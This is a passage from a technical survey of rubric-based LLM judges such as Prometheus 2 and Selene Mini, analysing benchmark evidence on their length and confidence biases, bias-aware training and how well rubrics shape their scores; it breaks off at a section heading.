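Prometheus 2 also agrees more with GPT-4 than with people. On FLASK, its scores had a correlation of 0.659 with GPT-4's scores and 0.555 with human scores. Noise in the human scores could explain this gap, as could preferences that the evaluator learned from GPT-4's feedback. Kim and colleagues call agreement an indirect way to assess an evaluator and say it may not be the best one.

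### A rubric for every question

FLASK applies the same 12 rubrics throughout, whereas *The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with a separate rubric for each question. The benchmark covers 77 tasks in nine areas of ability, and five evaluator models scored 100 language models on it.

*SPRI* (2025), a paper on writing principles for individual situations, says that people wrote the rubrics by hand and that human annotators scored answers by the same rubrics as the evaluators. It reports that these specific rubrics made the evaluators' judgments more accurate than either general criteria or criteria for a whole subject area. This supports the idea that evaluators do better when the rubric states what matters in each answer.

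Agreement with people was moderate. On 2,840 human judgments from the benchmark, the larger Prometheus 2 had a correlation of 0.472 with human scores, compared with 0.599 for GPT-4. Training helped even without a reference answer, since Prometheus 2 reached 0.424, compared with 0.320 for Mixtral.

Specific rubrics may reduce the influence of length on scores, but higher agreement with human and GPT-4 scores doesn't prove that they do. The answers are ordinary outputs from models of varying ability, so the longer ones may also be better. An evaluator's agreement could have risen because it recognised the right content more often, even if it still gave extra credit for length.

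### Whether a fine-tuned judge can replace GPT-4

Huang and colleagues tested four open judges, including the original Prometheus, on each other's test sets as well as their own. On Prometheus's own test with new rubrics, the 13B version's scores had a correlation of 0.869 with the intended scores, compared with 0.743 for GPT-4's. The other three tests require choosing the better of two answers, so the researchers had Prometheus score each answer and counted the higher-scoring one as its choice.

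| Test set | Prometheus 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM's | 54.2% | 84.2% |
| PandaLM's | 45.3% | 75.8% |
| Auto-J's | 47.8% | 56.9% |

To see how much understanding the in-house test requires, they also trained DeBERTa, a text classifier about 20 times smaller than a 7-billion-parameter language model, on Prometheus's data. It writes no feedback, yet it reached 0.813 on new rubrics, well above GPT-4. It also probably missed part of many prompts, because it read at most 512 tokens, and an answer and a reference answer of about 200 tokens each would leave little room for the instruction and the rubric.

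The classifier's scores correlated at 0.954 with those of a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on the same data, but at only 0.623 with GPT-4's. Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had turned the judges into classifiers for one task. At the very least, a high score on Feedback Bench is not good evidence that an evaluator reads and applies rubrics as a person would.

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing for bias when they used LLMBar, on which random guessing would score 50%. On its ordinary pairs, Prometheus 7B chose the better answer 53.0% of the time and GPT-4 93.5%. On the four sets in which the worse answer is more attractive on the surface, Prometheus scored between 17.4% and 32.6%, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. They interpret these results as a severe bias towards superficial qualities such as formality and verbosity.

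The result is worrying but hard to interpret. The attractive answers differ from the better ones in several ways at once, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test verbosity separately. Prometheus also did hardly better than chance on the ordinary pairs, so it may have been unable to judge many of them. If the researchers counted ties, where both answers get the same score, as mistakes, accuracy could also fall below 50% without any bias. They don't explain in the main text how they treated ties on LLMBar.

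Huang and colleagues still see a use for such judges on material close to their training data. They had JudgeLM or Auto-J judge the half of the cases it was most confident about and sent the rest to GPT-4. The combined accuracy came within two points of GPT-4's alone.

### Newer evaluators

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are now old models, so the early comparisons are little guide to how open evaluators compare with today's models. More recently, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested the open-weight decision model Perplexity Decider against GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from their developers' cheaper ranges. The four models applied the same rubrics to nine sets of material that people had already graded, from learners' essays to medical chatbot replies.

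In 27 comparisons, the Decider's main version was significantly more accurate than its rival in eight and significantly less accurate in five. The language-model judges cost between 18 and 357 times as much as the Decider. An open evaluator can therefore compete with inexpensive commercial judges on agreement with people, though the study did not include Selene Mini, R3, RubriX or the vendors' flagship models.

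On two of the nine sets, a judge may need little information to agree with human labels. On HelpSteer2, a rule that always predicts the same score matches the human label 60.0% of the time. All three language-model judges did worse. The Decider reached 63.1%, but its training data included HelpSteer2 labels. The other set, LFQA, contains long answers to questions from Reddit. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer is right 68.1% of the time, and no judge was significantly more accurate. If ChatGPT's answers were longer or sounded more assured, a judge biased toward those features could also have done well.

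Agreement between judges is no more reliable, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On the Decider's most confident errors in seven of the study's sets, the language-model judges had given the same wrong score 86.5% of the time, compared with about 48% expected if their errors were independent. In some of these cases the human label may be the mistake, but a developer who checks an evaluator against another model can easily overlook a bias that both share.

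### How a biased judge can agree with people

A simple calculation shows how much bias a high correlation can hide. Suppose that the correct scores under a rubric, T, run from 1 to 5 and are equally common. A judge reads quality perfectly but adds half a point for every 100 words above the average length:

S = T + 0.5l

Here l is the answer's length in hundreds of words above or below the average. If length is unrelated to quality, the correlation between the judge's scores and the correct ones is

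r = √(2 / (2 + 0.25v))

where 2 is the variance of T and v is the variance of l. If the standard deviation of length is 30 words, v is 0.09 and r is 0.994. The judge looks almost perfect, yet 200 words of padding would still earn an extra point. Even with a standard deviation of 100 words, r is 0.943, higher than Prometheus achieved in any of these tests.

Feedback Bench resembles the first case, because GPT-4 matched the lengths of the benchmark's answers, as it did in the training data. Kim and colleagues found no length trend there, but this is therefore weak evidence that Prometheus has no length bias.

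Human scores cause a different problem if the raters share the bias. Suppose the raters also add half a point per 100 words. The biased judge then correlates perfectly with them, while a judge that ignores length has a correlation of only 0.943 when the standard deviation of answer length is 100 words. A developer who picked the evaluator with the highest agreement would pick the biased one. It is hard to tell how often this happens. WebGPT's human raters preferred the longer answer slightly more often, but longer answers may have been more useful. Using GPT-4 as the standard has the same weakness, since copying any bias GPT-4 has would raise an evaluator's agreement with it.

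Human scores might be more informative about hedging. In the EMBER tests, people with a reference answer judged hedged answers as accurately as plain ones, so scores from a judge that penalizes hedging should differ from theirs. But the difference would be clear only if the test contained many hedged answers that were as good as the confident ones.

The penalty for balanced replies could be harder to notice. If raters gave the short, balanced reply about rent caps a 2 because it sounded indecisive, even though the rubric asked for a fair account of both sides, an evaluator that made the same mistake would match their score exactly.

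## Rubric-trained evaluators tested with injected length and confidence

A more direct way to test for bias is to make the worse of two answers longer or more confident and check whether the judge still picks the better one. In one test, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 reversed about half of its correct verdicts when the worse answer was made longer, and about two-thirds when it was made more confident. A general model of the same size that wasn't trained as a judge reversed fewer in both cases. Selene Mini did better than that general model on length but not on confidence. Training judges on examples of the misleading feature itself reduced reversals much further, but it may have taught them to prefer shorter or less confident answers.

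### How JudgeBiasBench injects a bias

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection of answer pairs in which people had marked the better answer. They drew 500 pairs for each of twelve biases. For length, assertiveness and five other features of style, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers in each pair. It added the feature to the worse answer and weakened or removed it in the better one, changing as little else as possible. The worse answer therefore became longer or more assertive, while the better one could become shorter or more tentative.

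To keep long answers from distorting the tests of other biases, the researchers used only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one.

A rewrite can accidentally improve the worse answer, so a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged every rewritten pair. A pair stayed in the test only if Gemini's verdict matched the original human preference, which left 291 pairs for length and 351 for assertiveness. Two PhD students then checked a sample of 16 pairs for each. In all 16 length pairs, the better answer was still better, and in 15 the rewrite had added length as intended. For assertiveness, 15 of the 16 pairs passed each check.

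The filter removed more than 40% of the length pairs. Some of these may have been valid pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged because of the padding. If so, the filter made the test easier, especially for judges that make the same mistakes as Gemini.

Each judge sees a pair before and after the rewriting. The main measure is the Bias Sensitivity Rate (BSR):

BSR = (pairs judged right before and wrong after) / (pairs judged right before)

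If a judge is right on 200 original pairs and wrong on 70 of those after the rewriting, its BSR is 35%.

### Reversal rates for length and confidence

The table gives the BSR, in percent, for some of the 18 judges in the study. JudgeLM and Auto-J are older fine-tuned judges that are not built around a supplied rubric. The Skywork model is a scalar reward model.

| Judge | Length | Assertiveness |
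|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 51.2 | 68.4 |
| Selene Mini (8B) | 23.9 | 43.8 |
| JudgeLM (7B) | 59.1 | 26.3 |
| Auto-J (13B) | 73.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 36.2 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 41.2 | 17.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 11.2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 7.0 |

Prometheus 2 also did badly on other features of style. Its BSR was 62.5% when the worse answer cited authorities and 68.6% when it contained more specific details. The study's counts of changed verdicts imply that Prometheus 2's accuracy across all twelve biases fell from 66.1% to 46.1%, slightly below chance.

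Rubric training did not give Prometheus 2 or Selene Mini the robustness of a strong general model. Zhou and colleagues suspect that current ways of fine-tuning judges encourage them to rely on superficial cues. The models' size and age also matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far more capable than any 7-billion-parameter evaluator, so it is fairer to compare the evaluators with the two Qwen models.

Comparing the columns may reveal more about the training data. Of the eleven judges that write their verdicts as text, nine have a higher BSR for length than for assertiveness. The two exceptions are Prometheus 2 and Selene Mini, the only two known to have trained on the Feedback Collection. We would expect this if GPT-4 hedged more in that dataset's low-scoring answers, since the dataset controlled length but not tone. But this isn't proof, because Selene Mini also trained on 15 other datasets, and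 one of the seven scalar reward models has the same pattern as these two judges.

### How much of a high BSR could be instability

A judge that changes its mind whenever the wording changes, in any direction, will also reverse some right verdicts. Suppose a judge ignores the injected feature but in effect decides again each time it sees a reworded pair. If its chance of being right on a given pair is p both times, then

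BSR = 1 − E[p²] / E[p] ≤ 1 − E[p]

where E is the average over all pairs and E[p] is the judge's accuracy. Instability alone therefore can't push the BSR above the judge's error rate.

That ceiling is about 34% for Prometheus 2. Its BSR is well above this for both length and assertiveness, so the injected features affected its verdicts unless its accuracy on those pairs was much lower than its overall 66.1%. Each BSR is based on roughly 200 correct verdicts, which gives a margin of error of six or seven points.

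Selene Mini was right on 75.2% of the original pairs, so instability alone could explain a BSR of up to about 25%. That could account for its BSR of 23.9% for length, but not its 43.8% for assertiveness. For the prompted Qwen2.5-7B, the ceiling is about 28%, so its BSR for length points to a real bias, while its BSR for assertiveness might not.

After the injections, Prometheus 2 corrected roughly a quarter of its wrong verdicts, even though adding a feature to the worse answer should rarely help a judge. Randomness in its output is probably not the main reason, because one scalar reward model, which always gives the same score to the same text, corrected 182 of its 623 wrong verdicts. Rewriting an answer to add one feature evidently also changes other things that affect the verdict.

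### What JudgeBiasBench leaves open

Zhou and colleagues do not say which rubric Prometheus 2 received or whether it had a reference answer. Both could matter a great deal, since Prometheus 2 agreed with people more than its base model did, but by a much smaller margin without a reference answer.

JudgeBiasBench also compares pairs of answers, a task that Prometheus 2 learned from rubrics without score descriptions. It does not test scoring one answer at a time with a full rubric, which should protect better against bias. Its results are therefore evidence against the claim that an evaluator resists these biases in general, but weaker evidence about an evaluator given a detailed rubric and a good reference answer.

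The rewriting also makes it unclear why a judge reverses its verdict. In the assertiveness test, the worse answer gains confident wording while the better one may lose it, so the judge could be rewarding "undoubtedly" or penalizing "possibly". In the EMBER tests, hedging accounted for most of the effect on other judges, and the same may be true here. In the length test, shortening the better answer could remove a detail that counted in its favor, although the human check suggests that this seldom changed which answer was better.

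*Auditing the Judge* criticizes bias tests more broadly for starting from lists of known biases and overlooking how strong a bias is. A BSR measures how often a verdict changes, but not how much padding it took to change it. JudgeBiasBench also leaves the balance penalty out of its twelve biases.

### Evaluators compared with their base models

Measuring the effect of evaluator training requires results for the same model before and after training. Zhou and colleagues did not test Mistral-7B, the model Kim and colleagues trained to make the smaller Prometheus 2. They did test Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base of Selene Mini, but for a different part of the study.

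| Judge | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy after injection | BSR, all twelve biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 71.2% | 56.9% | 31.6% |
| Selene Mini | 75.2% | 60.8% | 23.9% |

Evaluator training reduced reversals, as measured by BSR, by almost eight points. But both models lost just over 14 points of accuracy when the researchers added the biases. Selene Mini reversed fewer right verdicts than Llama, but it also corrected fewer wrong ones. The training may have made the judge more accurate and steadier without making it less biased. The figures cover all twelve biases together, so length bias could have fallen while another bias rose.

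In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) compare the larger Prometheus 2 with other judges. They built EvalBiasBench, 80 answer pairs covering six biases, by collecting cases in which judges failed, then editing them or writing new ones. They included a pair only when all the researchers agreed on which answer was objectively better. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, using its own prompt format. Only 17 pairs test length, so each judge's accuracy on length is based on 34 verdicts.

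| Judge | Accuracy on length pairs | Accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, base of the larger Prometheus 2 | 35.3% | 33.7% |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | 14.7% | 33.8% |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.5% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 86.9% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so both versions of Prometheus 2 consistently chose the longer, worse answer. The larger version was right on five of the 34 length verdicts, compared with 12 for its base model. A gap of seven verdicts on 17 pairs could be due to chance, and the two models did equally well across all six biases. Still, there is no sign that training on 1,000 rubrics made Mixtral more resistant to length bias.

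These pairs are deliberately deceptive, and Park and colleagues note that models in ordinary use may seldom write such answers. Prometheus 2's accuracy of 14.7% therefore doesn't show that it gets most everyday comparisons wrong. The smaller version chose the better answer in 78.0% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs, so unlike the original Prometheus, it can judge such pairs. But its accuracy fell to 22.4% on the hardest of the four deceptive sets.

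### OffsetBias and training on attractive wrong answers

Park and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with new training data. They reasoned that judges had learned to prefer GPT-4's style because GPT-4 had written most of the preferred answers in existing datasets, and those answers tended to be long. In their dataset, OffsetBias, GPT-4 wrote nearly all of the wrong answers, while various models wrote the right ones.

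The researchers first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers with a particular bias, but it struggled to make them difficult enough. Asking for particular errors worked better, and they settled on two methods.

The first produces good but off-topic answers. GPT-4 changes the user's instruction into a similar one with a different meaning, then answers the changed version. The right answer responds to the original instruction and comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset, so the judge has to choose a plainer answer that does what the user asked over a more polished one that doesn't.

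The second method takes a convincing answer and introduces an error, such as a false statement, an omission or irrelevant material. In one example, a fluent and otherwise plausible description of the kookaburra says the bird is native to Korea.

The researchers discarded any pair that two existing judges both got right. This filter and a check on answer quality removed about 60% of the pairs, leaving 8,504. They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct twice, once on 268,000 existing preference examples and once on the same examples plus OffsetBias.

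| Training of Llama 3 8B Instruct | Accuracy on length pairs | Accuracy on all EvalBiasBench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 51.2% |
| Existing preference data | 76.5% | 66.3% |
| Existing data and OffsetBias | 85.3% | 85.0% |

OffsetBias clearly helped overall, but most of the improvement on length came from the existing data. Adding OffsetBias corrected only three more of the 34 length verdicts. This fits poorly with the theory that existing preference data cause length bias. More likely, training on 268,000 comparisons makes a judge better at spotting what is wrong with an answer, so it relies less on length. Neither dataset trains a judge on a separate rubric for each example, yet the resulting judge did far better than Prometheus 2 on the same pairs. The base models differ, so the training data may not explain the whole gap.

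Park and colleagues also found that, on LLMBar, the judge trained on existing data became noticeably less accurate once the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one. A test that adds only a sentence or two could therefore miss a bias that appears with more padding.

### Bias-aware training

Zhou and colleagues also used wrong answers with attractive features, but each targeted a particular bias. They kept the better answer from each pair in a public preference dataset and had GPT-4o write new worse answers that contained a subtle error and emphasised a feature such as length or confidence.

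In one pair, a user asks what 2 plus 2 is, "but spooky". The better answer gives 4 in a spooky voice. The biased answer says the result is "undoubtedly 666", a number "universally recognized" for its eerie associations. GPT-4o then checked that the better answer in each pair was still better, which removed 11.9% of the biased answers. In one discarded pair, the user says, "I want to argue with you." The better answer was a short offer to debate, but the biased answer was a useful guide to arguing well.

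For judges that write their verdicts, the training has two stages. The judge first imitates written reasoning from GPT-4o on 100 examples per bias. It then goes through reinforcement learning with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each pair, the judge writes four judgments, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

reward = 1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0, minus 0.5 if the format is wrong

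The reward has no separate term for bias, but a judge that picks the longer answer in a bias-aware pair gets the verdict wrong and receives a lower reward.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways to separate the effect of the bias examples from that of the training method. The training data for the version with bias examples included one for every four ordinary pairs.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy after injection | BSR |
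|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Both stages, without bias examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
| Imitation, with OffsetBias | 74.8% | 66.9% | 20.5% |
| Both stages, with bias examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

Training on ordinary pairs reduced the BSR by about 6 points, and adding the bias examples reduced it by another 10. The second improvement required reinforcement learning. The BSR was still 26.4% after the imitation stage alone, whereas reinforcement learning alone reduced it to 12.7%.

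When the researchers raised the share of bias examples in steps, the BSR went from 10.8% to 15.1%, then to 11.1% and 11.9%. This uneven sequence suggests that two runs of the same recipe could differ by a few points, so small differences between these versions mean little. The fall from 20.7% to 10.8% is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

The table shows almost no benefit from OffsetBias, but the comparison is unfair because that judge did not go through reinforcement learning. Scalar reward models allow a cleaner comparison. With the same base model and loss, the BSR was 33.3% with ordinary data, 29.6% with OffsetBias added, and 14.4% with the bias-aware data. Targeting the biases directly seems to work better, though the bias-aware data had an advantage because the researchers designed it around the same list of biases as the test.

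They also tried a loss for scalar reward models that compares the better answer with all the worse ones at once:

L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the score of the better answer, s₋ is the score of the original worse answer, and sᵢ is the score of each new worse answer with an attractive feature. The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in score. If the better answer scores 2, the original worse answer scores 1, and a confident wrong answer scores 2.5, the loss is about 1.35. If the confident answer's score falls to 1, the loss drops to about 0.24. With this loss, the BSR fell slightly further, to 12.2%.

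Zhou and colleagues report only the overall BSR for their trained judges, so the results don't show how much of the improvement concerns length or confidence. They also don't describe any rubrics in the training data. The experiment is good evidence that bias examples help protect judges against bias, but it doesn't show how they would work in an evaluator that must follow a different rubric each time.

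### Whether the judges learned the opposite bias

Before bias-aware training, Qwen2.5-7B was about 10 points less accurate on the pairs with injected biases than on the originals. After training, it was 5 points more accurate on the injected pairs than on the originals. Two scalar reward models trained on the bias examples were also more accurate on the injected pairs, by 5 and 6.5 points. These results are a reason for caution, because the two accuracies should have been about equal if training had simply made the judge ignore the injected features.

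One possible explanation is that the judges learned to treat length and confidence as signs of a bad answer. In the bias examples, the answer with injected length or confidence is always the worse one. The same is true in the style tests, so a judge with a reversed bias would get an excellent score. The small model of training discussed earlier predicts this reversal when a judge is trained only on these pairs.

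The rewriting could also have made the worse answers easier to recognise. For example, an invented citation gives an attentive judge another reason to reject an answer. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Padding the better answer as well, as Lukassen and colleagues did, could show whether a judge penalizes length itself. The same test for confidence would use correct answers in firm language. This matters because "Call an ambulance now" is sometimes the best answer, and a judge that penalizes firm wording could mark it down.

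Park and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for OffsetBias. They describe it as a collection of counterexamples that "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction" and recommend using it only alongside ordinary preference data.

Adding more bias examples can also make a judge worse at its main task. Training with one bias example for every four ordinary pairs, rather than none, reduced agreement with the correct labels from 53.4% to 49.7% on JudgeBench and from 61.6% to 60.7% on RMB, another benchmark for judges. With equal numbers of bias examples and ordinary pairs, agreement on RMB dropped to 53.2%, and the BSR was no lower.

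### RM-Bench

RM-Bench is a benchmark for reward models that varies answers' style independently of their correctness. Its hard split pairs concise correct answers with longer, formatted wrong ones, so a judge biased toward length or formatting should do badly on it.

Zhou and colleagues report only overall agreement, which combines the hard split with easier comparisons. They count a verdict as right only if the judge picks the correct answer in both orders of presentation.

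| Judge | Overall agreement on RM-Bench |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 50.8% |
| Selene Mini, trained from it | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.8% |
| Same model, both stages without bias examples | 61.8% |
| Same model, both stages with bias examples | 59.3% |

Evaluator training helped Selene Mini here, but it's unclear from the overall figure whether the model became less sensitive to length or better at recognising correct answers. The overall figure is also ambiguous for the two trained versions of Qwen. Training on bias examples halved the BSR but slightly lowered agreement on RM-Bench. If the examples taught the judge to mark down long, formatted answers, it would do better on the hard split and worse where the correct answer is longer, and these changes could offset each other in the overall figure. Separate results for each split would help test whether the bias had reversed.

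### Reasoning and separate bias detectors

In JudgeBiasBench, judges that reason at length before deciding were among the most robust. OpenAI's o4-mini had a BSR of 30.5% for length and 10.3% for assertiveness, and DeepSeek-R1 had 22.5% and 11.6%. These judges also differ from the rest in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much reasoning contributed to their robustness.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison because its judge, Qwen3-4B, can run with reasoning on or off. The researchers took pairs of answers with a verifiable correct verdict and had another model make the worse answer in each pair more verbose. The judge kept its verdict 73.9% of the time without reasoning and 83.5% with it. On the hardest chat questions, reasoning raised this rate from 59.5% to 71.9%.

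Prometheus 2 also writes feedback before its verdict, so doing that is evidently not enough. It learned to imitate GPT-4's feedback, and imitation may be much less useful than working out which answer is right.

Another option leaves the judge unchanged and adds a second model to check its verdicts. *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2025) calls this second model a reasoning-based bias detector. It receives the two answers and the judge's verdict, writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict looks biased. If so, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. The process repeats until the detector finds no bias or the number of rounds reaches a set limit. Developers can use the detector with commercial models whose weights are secret.

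The researchers trained detectors on about 1,670 examples of reasoning by a larger model. Their length test uses school maths problems. In the original pairs, the right answer includes its full working, and a wrong answer from a weak model is slightly longer. In the biased pairs, the researchers cut the right answer to its final result, which averages about 2 tokens, while the wrong answer still averages 139.

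| Judge | Accuracy on biased pairs, alone | With the 8-billion-parameter detector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.6% | 91.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.6% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% | 92.0% |

The improvement is large, but the test is extreme because cutting the right answer to a bare number removes its explanation as well as its length. Some judges may have chosen the longer answer because it was the only one with any reasoning, which might be a reasonable criterion.

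The result for Llama 3.1 8B also suggests that the detector does more than remove bias. With the detector, the judge was right on 92% of the biased pairs, but it was right on both versions of a pair only 44% of the time. It was therefore right on at most 52% of the original pairs, where length was hardly a factor. Removing length bias alone should have brought its accuracy on the biased pairs back to roughly that level. The extra accuracy probably comes from the detector's own ability to do the maths.

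Yang and colleagues checked whether their detector had simply learned to favour short answers. They built a set in which the longer answer was always right and compared the detector, which writes out its reasoning, with a version trained only to label verdicts as biased or unbiased. The label-only version had learned to favour short answers, so its accuracy fell to zero, while the full detector still worked. Few other defences against length bias have been tested this way.

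The detector covers four biases but not confident wording, the weakness that stands out most in Prometheus 2 and Selene Mini. Training on confident wrong answers is still the defence against this bias with the most direct evidence, though it risks teaching the judge to distrust confident right answers.

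## Experiments that change only the rubric

A rubric's effect is easier to isolate when an experiment keeps the judge and the answers the same and changes only the instructions. Comparing different judges reveals little about the rubric, because the models differ in many other ways. In experiments that changed only the instructions, adding a detailed rubric to a prompt that already named the criterion improved agreement with people only slightly, and trivial changes to the rubric's layout altered about a quarter of the scores. Most of these studies measured agreement or stability rather than bias. The one that measured a penalty for hedging kept the rubric the same and changed the instructions around it.

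### How much detail a judge needs

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, gave judges three increasingly detailed prompts. The generic prompt asked for a quality score from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The next prompt added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality". The last added a definition of the criterion and a description of each score, such as "The story is full of absurd things" for a 1. No prompt included a reference answer. The researchers measured how well the scores correlated with human ratings on eight datasets covering 34 criteria, from the fluency of news summaries to the surprise in short stories.

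They also tried using no prompt at all. For this they took the model's perplexity, which measures how unexpected it finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

Here x is the task, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, and p is the probability the model gives each token. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 10. Perplexity does not depend on any scoring criterion. If it matches human ratings as well as a prompted score does, the prompted judge may also be rewarding familiar text.

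| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion name | Full rubric | Perplexity, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 | – |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 | 0.295 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 | 0.288 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 | 0.324 |
| Prometheus 2 | – | – | 0.266 | 0.333 |

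Across the six general models, naming the criterion raised the correlation by about 0.04 on average, and the full rubric added less than 0.02 more. GPT-4-Turbo gained almost nothing from the score descriptions, and Phi-3 did worse with them. Only the two smallest models gained more than 0.05. This fits Soumik's finding that a generic five-part rubric barely changed how often judges agreed with people.

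The result for Prometheus 2 gives some reason to doubt rubric training. Its perplexity predicted human ratings better than the scores it gave with a full rubric, and those scores were no better than Mistral's. Prometheus 2 was at a disadvantage, though, because it learned to grade with a reference answer and had none here. Murugadoss and colleagues left out its results for the two simpler prompts because they were very poor, so it evidently needs its prompt in the expected form.

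### Where the descriptions helped

The averages combine tasks with very different gains. On TheNextChapter, a set of machine-written stories, the correlation averaged over judges rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.273 with the criterion name and 0.340 with the full rubric. On Roscoe, which contains step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems, it rose from 0.294 to 0.349 and then to 0.392. On news summaries, the total improvement was only 0.03.

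Murugadoss and colleagues found that full rubrics helped most with criteria about how engaging a text is, such as empathy and surprise. A judge model can score fluency reasonably well without a detailed description, but the word "surprise" doesn't specify how much surprise a story needs for a 4. The same could be true of balance in answers to policy questions. If judges tend to prefer a clear recommendation, naming the criterion "balance" may not be enough to make them reward a fair account of both sides, and the score descriptions could matter more than they do for fluency. None of the 34 criteria tests this directly.

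Adding detail to the rubric sometimes lowered the judge's correlation with human ratings. For insightfulness, the correlation was 0.327 with the generic prompt, 0.444 with only the criterion's name, and 0.339 with the full rubric. A rubric can poorly describe what the human raters had in mind, and a judge that follows it will then agree with them less.

For readability, perplexity had a correlation of 0.731 with human ratings, against 0.341 for judges with the full rubric. People presumably find predictable text easier to read. A sentence that repeats an earlier point is easy to predict, so padding an answer with such sentences may lower its perplexity. A judge that favored predictable text could then prefer the padded version, even though perplexity is an average over tokens and doesn't measure length. This is a guess, because Murugadoss and colleagues did not pad any answers.

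A rubric also could not make up for an evaluator's lack of ability. On the logical correctness of answers, GPT-4's scores correlated with human scores at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. Only GPT-4 readily gave low scores, while the others regularly graded incorrect answers as very good.

### Whether the verdict follows from the criterion scores

A judge can score every criterion and then base its verdict on something else. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of this called schematic adherence. The judges compared pairs of answers to questions from Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. In a single reply, each judge rated the pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then considered how much each criterion mattered for that question, and finally gave an overall verdict.

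The measure fits an equation that predicts the overall verdict, oᵢ, from the five criterion scores, fᵢ₁ to fᵢ₅:

ôᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + β₅fᵢ₅

The share of variation in the verdicts that the criterion scores explain is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σᵢ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ō is the average verdict. Feuer and colleagues also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way, and used whichever version explained more. An R² of 1 means that the criterion scores fully determine the verdict.

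| Judge | Share of the verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges fail to apply the rubric. Their figures probably overstate the failure, because the prompt has the judge choose new weights for each question, while the equation uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose a judge follows the prompt and decides half of its cases on correctness alone and the other half on style alone. If the two scores are unrelated, the equation will explain only 50% of its verdicts.

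This objection is weaker if the criterion scores are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.93 between correctness and style, the equation would explain 96.5% of the same judge's verdicts. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. If that figure applies to single verdicts, varying weights can account for little of the unexplained share. If it describes how the criteria rank whole models, the objection mostly holds.

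Formatting problems may also explain part of DeepSeek's result. The researchers could not extract a score from 8–40% of its replies, depending on the set-up, and they counted each missing score as a tie.

The unexplained part could be length, tone, a sensible consideration that the rubric omits, or randomness, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them. A high R² doesn't prove that a judge is fair either. A judge biased toward long answers might raise its scores for correctness, completeness and style, then reach a verdict fully consistent with those inflated scores. The high correlations between criteria are a warning sign of this. Padding ought to lower an answer's conciseness without improving its completeness, so a judge whose scores for the two rise and fall together may be basing all five scores on one general impression.

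A leaderboard can hide this problem. When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into the benchmark's usual ratings for whole models, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in those ratings, but that fit does not show how the judge reached any single verdict.

### Computing the verdict from the criteria

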